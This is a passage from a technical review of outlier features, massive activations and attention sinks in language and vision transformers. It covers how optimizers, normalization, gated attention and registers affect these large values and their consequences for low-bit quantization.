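Some of the improvement may come from scaling down what each layer adds, which the new block does in addition to removing normalization. That scaling alone reduced outliers in pre-norm models.

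### Learning rates, epsilon and SOAP

He and colleagues also changed the optimizer. Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing convergence in their 130-million-parameter models.

Raising Adam's constant $\epsilon$, which is usually $10^{-8}$ and too small to affect most updates, also reduced outlier features. Suppose a weight has $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both equal to $10^{-7}$. With the usual $\epsilon$, its update, $m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, is about 0.9, nearly as large as for a weight with gradients a thousand times bigger. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, the update falls to about 0.01, while updates for weights with much larger gradients barely change. Adam then equalizes step sizes across weights less and behaves more like gradient descent. In the 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, the larger $\epsilon$ lowered peak kurtosis to below 10 but made training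 much slower.

SOAP, an optimizer by Vyas and colleagues, reduces outliers without this loss of speed. Like OrthoAdam, it runs Adam in rotated coordinates, but it chooses the rotation from the gradients instead of at random, and updates it as the gradients change. For the gradient $G$ of a weight matrix, it keeps running averages of $GG^{\top}$ and $G^{\top}G$, uses their eigenvectors as new axes, applies AdamW in those axes and rotates the update back.

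To test both changes, He and colleagues trained OPT models with 125 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens, then converted their weights and activations to 8 bits.

| Block | Training settings | Kurtosis | Perplexity before conversion | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | Default | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Pre-norm | No dropout, higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
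| Pre-norm | Same, with larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Pre-norm | No dropout, higher learning rate, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | Default | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected | No dropout, higher learning rate | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | No dropout, higher learning rate, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Quantizing to 8 bits raised the default model's perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4, but raised the perplexity of the model with SOAP and no normalization only from 14.71 to 14.87. Some of the improvement came from the other settings, so the fairest comparison for SOAP is with the pre-norm model that also had no dropout and a higher learning rate. Against that model, SOAP lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 59.0 to 16.43.

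Kurtosis only roughly predicted the damage from 8-bit quantization. The larger $\epsilon$ reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6, but the 8-bit perplexity rose from the default model's 63.4 to 216.2. The high perplexities also varied widely with the data used to set the 8-bit range, and the default model's had a standard deviation of 50.1 over three repeats.

Using SOAP greatly reduced outliers in a model that kept normalization, as did removing normalization from a model that kept AdamW. These results support He and colleagues' suspicion that normalization and the optimizer interact to produce extreme outliers, but do not show how each step of the process works.

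### Why some rotations slow Adam down

OrthoAdam and SOAP both rotate the coordinates in which Adam works. Maes and colleagues found that this kind of change slowed GPT-2's training in their experiments. Rotating the residual stream does little harm because it mixes only weights that share a neuron. Mixing weights across a whole layer did more harm, and mixing them across the whole network did the most.

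OrthoAdam mixes all the weights in a matrix, so one would expect it to do somewhat worse than Adam. Kaul and colleagues found only a small difference. With the modified softmax, the longer-trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 had a perplexity of 22.8 with OrthoAdam and 22.7 with Adam. The studies may agree more than they seem to, because late in training even a small difference in loss can take many steps to make up.

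*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* offers an explanation for the slowdown in terms of curvature, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, contains this information. The paper proves a bound on Adam's convergence that improves as the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries gets smaller. Suppose there are two weights and all the curvature, of size 1, lies along the first. The Hessian and its version after a 45-degree rotation are

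$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature is the same, but the sum of absolute values has doubled from 1 to 2. In experiments with GPT-2, this sum also rose after rotation, and Adam trained more slowly. Rotated Adam did worse than a variant of gradient descent in which all weights share one adaptive step size.

Maes and colleagues found that a simpler explanation, based on the largest entry of the gradient, did not fit their results. Some proofs that Adam converges assume a limit on this entry, and a lower limit should mean faster training. Rotating all the parameters of a trained GPT-2 lowered the largest gradient entry from 0.883 to 0.015, much as rotation flattens an outlier in a representation. But Adam still trained more slowly in rotated coordinates.

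A well-chosen rotation can speed Adam up. Maes and colleagues computed the singular vectors of each layer's gradient, the directions along which a matrix acts independently, and rotated the weights to match, updating the rotation every 200 steps. GPT-2 then trained faster than on the standard axes. SOAP, which follows a similar idea, also converged faster per step than AdamW in He and colleagues' experiments. The standard axes are better for Adam than random ones but not the best available, and fast training does not require the outliers that come with them.

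### Optimizers that ignore the axes

Singh's 2026 analysis gives a general test for whether an optimizer depends on the axes. Suppose an update uses only the current gradient $G$, and rotating the weights by $Q$ turns $G$ into $GQ$. The update rotates with the gradient for every $Q$ exactly when it has the form $H(GG^{\top})G$, where $H$ can be any matrix that depends only on $GG^{\top}$. The rotation leaves $GG^{\top}$ unchanged because $(GQ)(GQ)^{\top}=GQQ^{\top}G^{\top}=GG^{\top}$.

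Gradient descent, Shampoo and Muon respect rotations under this test and its extension to optimizers with memory, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not. Muon splits the averaged gradient into singular vectors and gives each the same strength, an operation that does not depend on the coordinates. Singh's comparison of nine optimizers did not include SOAP, but the same reasoning suggests that it also respects rotations. If the weights rotate, the eigenvectors rotate with them, so the inner AdamW receives the same numbers up to sign and order.

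A version of Adam with one $v$ shared by all weights also passes the test, but it needed about eight times as many steps as ordinary Adam on Singh's matrix-recovery task. Singh did not measure outlier features, so the test predicts only which optimizers do not themselves favor particular axes. An architecture with a separate scale for each coordinate can still favor some axes over others.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, addressed both causes at a much larger scale. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using Muon and an RMSNorm with a single scale. They also added a learned projection after the embedding to spread out large values that arise in the embedding. The model had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. Quantized to 4 bits, it averaged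 35.7 across ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The changes added only 2% in training overhead.

Park and colleagues changed the optimizer and the architecture together, so *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that Muon's share of the effect has yet to be isolated. Muon alone may not prevent large outliers, since *S2D* reports them in models trained with Muon as well as with AdamW. *S2D* proposes correcting them after pretraining, for example during fine-tuning.

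Small outliers do not guarantee that a model will work well in 4 bits either. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers, stopping all models of a given size at the same loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. Muon gave the lowest max-to-median ratio and Shampoo the highest. Yet at 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 47.8% for Muon, 62.5% for AdamW and 63.9% for Shampoo. Neither this ratio nor kurtosis predicted which 760-million-parameter models would keep their accuracy.

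Vlassis and colleagues explain this by following the error through the network. Each layer adds its own rounding error and passes on the error from earlier layers, which it may amplify. The max-to-median ratio reflects only the error that arises in one place.

Shampoo's high ratio seems to contradict the finding by He and colleagues that optimizers of this kind reduce outliers. One likely reason is that Vlassis and colleagues report the ratio at the end of the last block. He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers, where their Outlier Protected and pre-norm models had similar kurtosis. The two studies' models also differ in other ways, including where they apply normalization.

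### Rotating a model after training

Another approach rotates the trained model without changing how it is trained. QuaRot, as He and colleagues describe it, applies random Hadamard rotations before quantization, and SpinQuant learns the rotations instead. A Hadamard matrix of width $d$ has entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, so it spreads each coordinate evenly across all $d$ coordinates. *KurTail*, by Akhondzadeh, Bojchevski and colleagues, chooses the rotation by minimizing kurtosis directly.

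One can build a rotation of the residual stream into the neighboring matrices, as Elhage and colleagues did with a trained model. Inside a feedforward block, the values have just passed through a nonlinearity, so the rotation has to be an extra operation every time the model runs. OrthoAdam and SOAP don't add this operation because they rotate only during training.

Rotation also works less well for massive activations. At a width of 4,096, it spreads a single value of 2,500 across all coordinates, adding or subtracting about 39 at each one. If 4-bit rounding has to cover about ±43 with whole numbers from −7 to 7, each step is about 6 wide, and differences of 1 between ordinary values mostly disappear. *SmoothRot* (2025) found that QuaRot's rotation alone handled such values poorly at the input to the second matrix of feedforward blocks, where they often exceeded 1,000. Rescaling individual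 coordinates before the rotation brought them below 0.5, more than a 30-fold improvement over QuaRot. *OffQ* (2026) describes full 4-bit quantization as still unreliable even with the best rotation methods. It uses a rotation that turns the outlier into a constant offset for each group of coordinates, which standard formats can store separately.

A rotated model still works with its large values off the axes, but those values remain along another direction, so rotation cannot show whether the model needs them. Training without outliers is a better test. Models trained with SOAP, OrthoAdam or the Outlier Protected block performed about as well as ordinary ones, so a transformer can learn to predict text without coordinates much larger than the rest.

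A model trained with OrthoAdam or SOAP could still have a large component that all inputs share, in a direction not aligned with the axes. Kurtosis would not detect this component, but the similarity between representations of different inputs can reveal it because that measure does not depend on the axes. In the AdamW models of He and colleagues, with and without normalization, layers with low kurtosis also tended to represent different inputs less similarly. This suggests that the Outlier Protected block shrinks the shared component, while a change of optimizer may only move it off the axis.

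## Llama and Qwen: extreme values on a few tokens

Sun and colleagues found massive activations, extreme values that occur on only a few tokens, in language models from several developers. Within each model, they always occur in the same few coordinates, but which tokens they occur on differs between models.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
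| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

In Llama 2 70B, some values exceed 15,000. Sun and colleagues suggest that these values occur on the first token because every text has one, and on words like "and" because little meaning is lost when a model overwrites their representations.

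In Llama 2 7B and 13B, these values are necessary but can be held constant. When Sun and colleagues replaced the values with their averages, the 13B model's perplexity stayed at 4.88, but setting them to zero raised it to 5,729. The 7B model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75% with zeros but only to 68.94% with averages. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did not hurt performance.

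### One block adds the values and another cancels them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where the extreme values come from. The paper numbers attention and feedforward blocks separately, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B contain 64 blocks. Block 4, the feedforward block of layer 2, adds the extreme values to the residual stream. They stay there until block 62, the feedforward block of layer 31, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 adds the values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them.

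The blocks in between write to the same coordinates, but their contributions are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. This agrees with the earlier measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues, in which the values appeared in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

### Why the same coordinates spike together

Llama and Qwen use a type of feedforward block called SwiGLU. For a normalized input $h$, it computes

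$$F(h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),\qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU barely changes large positive numbers (5 becomes 4.97) and moves large negative ones close to zero. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changed the length or direction of $W_{\text{gate}}h$ for tokens that were about to receive massive activations, so we can replace $\text{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$ for them.

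Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $c_{ki}$ be the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to output coordinate $k$. Then

$$F(h)_k\approx\sum_i c_{ki}(g_i^{\top}h)(u_i^{\top}h)=h^{\top}U_kh,\qquad U_k=\sum_i c_{ki}\,g_iu_i^{\top}.$$

Each output coordinate is thus a quadratic function of the input. Transposing $U_k$ doesn't change the result, so we can use the symmetric matrix $S_k=\frac12(U_k+U_k^{\top})$ instead. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_j$ of length 1, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, and

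$$h^{\top}S_kh=\sum_j\lambda_j(s_j^{\top}h)^2.$$

For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than all the others. Calling it $\lambda_k$ and its eigenvector $s$, we can drop the other terms. RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt d$ (with its learned scales folded into the weight matrices), so if $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$,

$$F(h)_k\approx\lambda_k(s^{\top}h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

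The paper's derivation ends with $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which appears to be missing a square on $\sqrt d\cos\theta$. At a width of 4,096, the square changes the result by a factor of 64 for a perfectly aligned token.

The square makes the block very selective. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$, which makes $d\cos^2\theta$ about 1, while a cosine of 0.9 makes it about 3,300. These numbers give only a rough idea of the contrast, because the approximation of SiLU doesn't hold for ordinary tokens.

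The formula also explains why the coordinates spike together. Their matrices $S_k$ have nearly the same main eigenvector, so $\cos\theta$ is nearly the same for all of them, and the ratio between two coordinates is about $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ for any token. For these coordinates, $W_{\text{down}}$ has unusually large entries for certain hidden neurons, whose rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. These neurons may be why the eigenvectors nearly match. If one of them dominates, its value is close to the square of a single projection, and only the output weight $c_{ki}$ differs between coordinates.

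Measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this account. In one example, the four extreme values in Llama 2 7B had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to the other, the ratio between the two values is nearly the same in both tokens (1.69 and 1.68), even though one token's values are more than three times as large. Across 100 texts, the standard deviation was 5.5% of the mean in both coordinates of the largest pair, as one would expect if the two values grow and shrink together.

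Massive activations can form without SwiGLU, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model with a single linear layer in place of each feedforward block, and another that used only attention. The largest values reached 688 in the first and 637 in the second, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, but they built up over many layers instead of appearing in one.

### Why the first token spikes

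The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. For this token, an attention block multiplies the normalized representation by the same matrix in every text. Training can therefore adjust the early blocks to turn the first token toward $s$, whatever follows it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary token in the first position, over 98% produced massive activations in all seven models they tested. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had apparently changed little during training. Tokens rarely produced massive activations in later positions.

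Full stops and line breaks develop extreme values in a similar way. In several early-layer heads, each of these tokens attends mostly to itself, so it passes through nearly the same fixed transformation as a first token.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the extreme values to one layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalization before that layer's feedforward block enlarges the first token more than the others, because the token's representation is concentrated on coordinates with large learned scales. The feedforward block then amplifies it much further. This is compatible with the quadratic formula, which includes the learned scales in the weight matrices. Some models have more than one such layer, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues list blocks in two layers for Qwen2.5 7B.

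### From extreme values to attention sinks

Normalization removes almost all the differences between these tokens. In the Llama 2 7B example, one token has magnitudes of 2,622 and 1,547 in the two coordinates. RMSNorm without learned scales turns these into about 55 and 33, while a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. A token with magnitudes of 802 and 477 also ends up with about 55 and 33, so the next attention block receives almost the same input for both tokens.

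An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from every earlier token. The key is the token's normalized representation multiplied by a matrix, so tokens with massive activations have nearly the same key in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key, which makes these tokens attention sinks, meaning that they receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In Llama 2 7B, attention starts to concentrate on these tokens in layer 3, just after the massive activations appear.

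Such a token is useful to attention heads because softmax weights must add up to 1. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) explain in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a head must distribute this weight even when no earlier token is relevant, and that only the first token is visible to all the others. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 1 and each of 20 other tokens a score of −3. The sink then receives 73% of the attention. If one of the other tokens matches the query and its score rises to 4, that token receives 94% and the sink only 5%.

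If the sink has weight $p$ and value vector $v_s$, the head's output is

$$p\,v_s+(1-p)\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Sink tokens tend to have small value vectors, so the main effect is to multiply $\bar v$ by $1-p$. In the example, that factor is 0.27 without a match and 0.95 with one. The sink allows the head to contribute little when it has found nothing useful.

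Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the attention sinks added almost the same vector to every token's output, much like a bias. They then trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, to test whether a model that already had such a bias would still develop massive activations. It had none and performed as well as the standard model. Adding an ordinary sink token at the start of the text did not remove them. The modified softmax tested with OrthoAdam works similarly to the extra key and value, acting like an added token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero.

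### Removing spikes and sinks separately

Massive activations can produce sinks, but sinks don't necessarily require them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models based on the Llama design, changing one thing at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text received over 30% of the attention on average.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
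|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalize only queries and keys on the input side | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |
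| Gated attention, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gated attention, one gate per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Normalizing each block's output limits how much a block can add to the stream, which removes most of the spike but leaves the sinks. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, applied to each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. The DynamicTanh model had more sinks than the standard one and still used the first token as a sink, so there must be other ways to make a token's key stand out.

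Training only on predictions with a long context had the opposite effect. The largest value rose tenfold, yet far fewer heads had a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby tokens, by letting them ignore distant ones when the context is short.

None of these changes raised perplexity, but the models had little training. The stated budget is 100 billion tokens, though the listed 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each add up to only 10 billion.

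Gated attention removed most of the attention sinks and extreme values. It multiplies the output of attention by a gate, which is a number or vector computed from the token's current representation. When no token is relevant to a head, the gate can reduce the head's output, so the head doesn't have to send its attention to the first token. The gate has to depend on the current representation. When each head had a fixed learned gate instead, 41.3% of heads still had a sink and the largest value was 1,884. A single gate shared by all heads left sinks in 31.2% of them, presumably because different heads need to be active at different times.

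### How massive activations grow during training

Which coordinates become largest seems to depend on chance in training, as it did in BERT. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open model, trained with different random seeds. The sink token's three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the default version, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already ahead of the others by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

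Their size depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Let $w$ be the weights that write to one coordinate, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\delta$ the weight-decay coefficient and $\tilde g$ the gradient after Adam has divided it by $\sqrt v$. Each step changes $w$ to $w-\eta(\tilde g+\delta w)$, so for small steps its length grows when

$$-\frac{\langle w,\tilde g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}>\delta.$$

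In Pythia-410m, the same ratio computed with the raw gradient was about 0.0001 for the large coordinates, far below the weight-decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam rescaled the gradient, the ratio was above 0.01 for the large coordinates and near zero for random ones. Adam's separate scaling for each weight therefore helps keep these coordinates large, which supports the earlier evidence that the optimizer matters. This scaling does not explain why only some of the large coordinates survive, since those that later collapsed had similar ratios.

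McClendon and colleagues also trained a 51-million-parameter model with different amounts of weight decay, $\delta$. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\delta^{-1/2}$, so cutting weight decay to a quarter would about double it. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, removing weight decay also raised the largest value, from 3,818 to 12,275, and made perplexity slightly worse, at 10.4.

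Chen, Lin and Yao use gradients to explain why training makes these values so large, even though normalization hides most of their size from the next block. McClendon and colleagues build on this explanation. Every token that attends to the sink also sends a gradient back to it, so the sink accumulates gradients from much of the text. Normalization divides a gradient by roughly the root mean square of the representation, so a very large value protects the sink from large updates. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed as this explanation predicts, and the product of its size and the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The effect depends on the token's total size, and the largest coordinate contributes only part of that size in their small model.

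### Models with few full-attention layers

If massive activations serve softmax attention, they should depend on where a model uses it. Many recent models alternate ordinary "full" attention with linear attention, which has no softmax and keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows the sink token through such models.

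In models where one layer in 12 used full attention, the largest values within each stretch of linear-attention layers appeared in the last layer, immediately before full attention, in at least 99.4% of cases. This held for five types of linear attention at two model sizes. In 340-million-parameter models with only one full-attention layer, moving that layer also moved the spike. This is good evidence that the model produces the spike for the attention layer that follows.

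The values fell again between full-attention layers, but they fell less when those layers were closer together. In one type of model with 1.3 billion parameters, the values between spikes averaged 18% of the height of the neighboring spikes when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. The same pattern appeared in 12 released models with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5. The long plateau in Llama may therefore occur because every layer uses the spike, so canceling it early would have no benefit.

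Deleting the four largest of these values before each full-attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to the intact models, though this doesn't show that the values carry information about the text. Su and colleagues also found that gates on the full-attention layers made the spikes much smaller but didn't eliminate them.

### Whether the large values are needed

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that one can remove massive activations or sinks without harming a model. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that large values serve a useful function during training, and that removing them is harmful unless something else serves that function.

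Their argument covers outlier features as well as massive activations. Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, has no pronounced massive activations, and its values never exceeded 38.5 in their tests. But coordinate 1572 is still larger than all the others on every token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learned sink in its attention, also has outlier features without massive activations. Outlier features and massive activations can also share a coordinate, though they never did in Llama 2. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is large on most tokens and exceeds 1,000 on the first.

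Qiu and colleagues propose that an outlier feature works through normalization, much as an attention sink works through softmax. The outlier causes normalization to shrink the other coordinates. This can be its main effect on the next block, because the learned scale applied afterward can make the outlier itself negligible. In one of their models, the scale for the outlier coordinate fell to 0.004, while most scales were close to 1.

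Even an outlier that is constant across tokens can preserve some of the difference in size between their ordinary values after RMSNorm. Without the outlier, RMSNorm brings all tokens to the same size. With a constant outlier of 60 in a representation of width 1,000, a token whose ordinary values are around 1 ends up with values around 0.47, and one whose ordinary values are around 2 ends up with values around 0.73.

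To test whether this matters, they trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens, with and without restrictions on large values. GatedNorm, in the last row, is their replacement for the rescaling.

| Model | Largest value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, values clipped at 100 | Diverged | Diverged |
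| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping at 100 made training fail in the standard model, but a model with gated attention trained even when clipped at 10. Its loss was 0.003 higher than without clipping, which may be within the normal variation between training runs. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that a standard transformer depends on large values for attention, and weaker evidence that it also needs outlier features.

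The results for DynamicTanh conflict. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no loss in performance, whereas Qiu and colleagues' training loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, which raises perplexity by about 29%. Different learning rates may explain much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model diverged at 0.001 and trained successfully only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their standard recipe. At that rate, the standard model may gain little from whatever stability the large values provide. The studies also differ in model size and training data, so only a comparison of both models at several learning rates in the same setup could settle the question.

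Models trained with OrthoAdam or SOAP performed well without large coordinates. This doesn't refute the argument, because a large component spread across many coordinates would shrink the rest in the same way.

In a trained Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues zeroed coordinates of the first token's input to attention from layer 7 onward, starting with those that had the largest learned normalization scales. Zeroing 10% of the coordinates raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9%. Fine-tuning the model with all the coordinates zeroed recovered most of the loss, bringing accuracy to 62.2%. Much of the damage therefore came from weights that had adapted to the sink, as with the outliers in BERT. Shi and colleagues conclude that weakening a sink is better than removing it, although the gain was small.

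The replacement that Qiu and colleagues propose adds a gate after each normalization layer as well as in attention. If $y$ is the output of RMSNorm, GatedNorm computes

$$y'=\sigma\big(W_2\,\text{SiLU}(W_1y)\big)\odot y,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $W_1$ reduces the representation to a few coordinates (16, for example) before $W_2$ expands it again. The model can now shrink any coordinate directly, without a large value elsewhere. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this added about 5% to the running time.

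A learned vector can also move the outlier into the weights. It multiplies the representation just before RMSNorm, so a moderate value in the residual stream becomes large only inside the normalization layer. This reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 640 and slightly improved the loss. In a model with 24 billion parameters, however, 4-bit quantization lowered average benchmark scores more with the learned vector (from 53.0 to 49.8) than with gated attention alone (from 52.7 to 50.9) or with gated attention and GatedNorm (from 54.8 to 53.4).

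## Vision transformers: high-norm patches

A vision transformer treats an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model treats a text. It cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, which gives $N=HW/P^2$ patches (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*). For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three color values per pixel, each of these patches contains 768 numbers, which a learned matrix turns into the patch's first representation. The model also adds information about the patch's position and usually includes a class token, whose final representation stands for the whole image.

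In Llama and Qwen, extreme values appear mostly on the first token, the only one that all the others can attend to. In a standard vision transformer, every token can attend to every other, so no position is unique in this way. Extreme values still appear, but on patches that differ from image to image.

### Bright spots in the background

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect in DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. The model's attention maps show how much attention the class token gives each patch in the last layer. These maps had isolated bright spots in plain background, which the maps of its predecessor, DINO, did not have.

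The patches at these spots had representations with very large norms, where the norm is the length of the vector, $\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}$. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. The outliers' norms were roughly ten times those of ordinary patches. The distribution had two separate peaks, which made it easy to choose 150 as the cutoff, though other models need a different one.

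Darcet and colleagues compared each patch's initial representation with those of its four neighbors to find out where high-norm patches occur. High-norm patches resembled their neighbors much more than other patches did, as patches of sky or wall would. They were also more common near the edges of images, where photographs tend to show background.

Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had high-norm patches. In the largest, which has 40 layers, their norms separated from those of other patches at around layer 15, and only after the first third of training. *DINOv3* (2025) also reports them in a model with 7 billion parameters. Model size alone does not determine whether they appear. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found them in small versions of DeiT-III, which learns from labeled images, and of OpenCLIP, an open version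 of CLIP. The base-size OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one. Neither group could identify which part of training causes them.

### What the patches encode

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear models to predict different kinds of information from a single patch's final representation in the largest DINOv2 model. If a linear model succeeds, the representation must contain that information in an accessible form.

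| Prediction from one token | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm patches have lost much of the information about their own position and pixels. But in a picture of an aircraft, a single high-norm patch that probably shows only sky can be used to identify the aircraft almost as well as the class token can. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store and process information about the whole image.

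Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed both results in the same model, with a larger gap on ImageNet (68.3% for high-norm patches against 50.0% for normal ones). High-norm patches also gave better classification and worse pixel reconstruction in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. The loss of position information was less clear. In OpenCLIP, predictions from high-norm patches gave the exact position slightly more often than those from normal patches (8.2% against 6.8%), but were further off on average.

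The pattern did not hold in PVT, a vision transformer that lowers the resolution of its representation in stages. Its high-norm tokens predicted their position perfectly and gave worse classification results than normal tokens, so a large norm doesn't indicate the same thing in every architecture.

### Registers

Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra tokens with learned starting values and no image content, where the model could store global information outside the image. Registers take part in attention like other tokens, but the model discards them at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation.

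Training new versions of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers removed the high-norm patches. The large norms moved to the registers, and the spots disappeared from the attention maps. One register was enough, although adding more improved ImageNet accuracy. Classifying aircraft types from a register gave 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from a high-norm patch in a model without registers. The ordinary patches kept about as much local information as before.

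Registers helped most with object discovery. The LOST algorithm selects a patch that resembles few others, treats it as part of an object, and expands from it to draw a box. A high-norm patch in the sky may also resemble few others, which would start the search in the wrong place. On a standard set of photographs, registers raised the share of correctly located objects from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. With that model, LOST used the value vectors from the attention layer, and the matrix that computes them already filtered out the outliers.

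### Register neurons and untrained registers

Adding registers this way requires retraining the model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by finding out how the large norms arise. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the large norms appeared after the feedforward block of layer 6, and the class token then attended strongly to the same patches. Fewer than 10 of that block's neurons were consistently very active on these patches. In the large DINOv2 model, the norms jumped at layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons showed this pattern.

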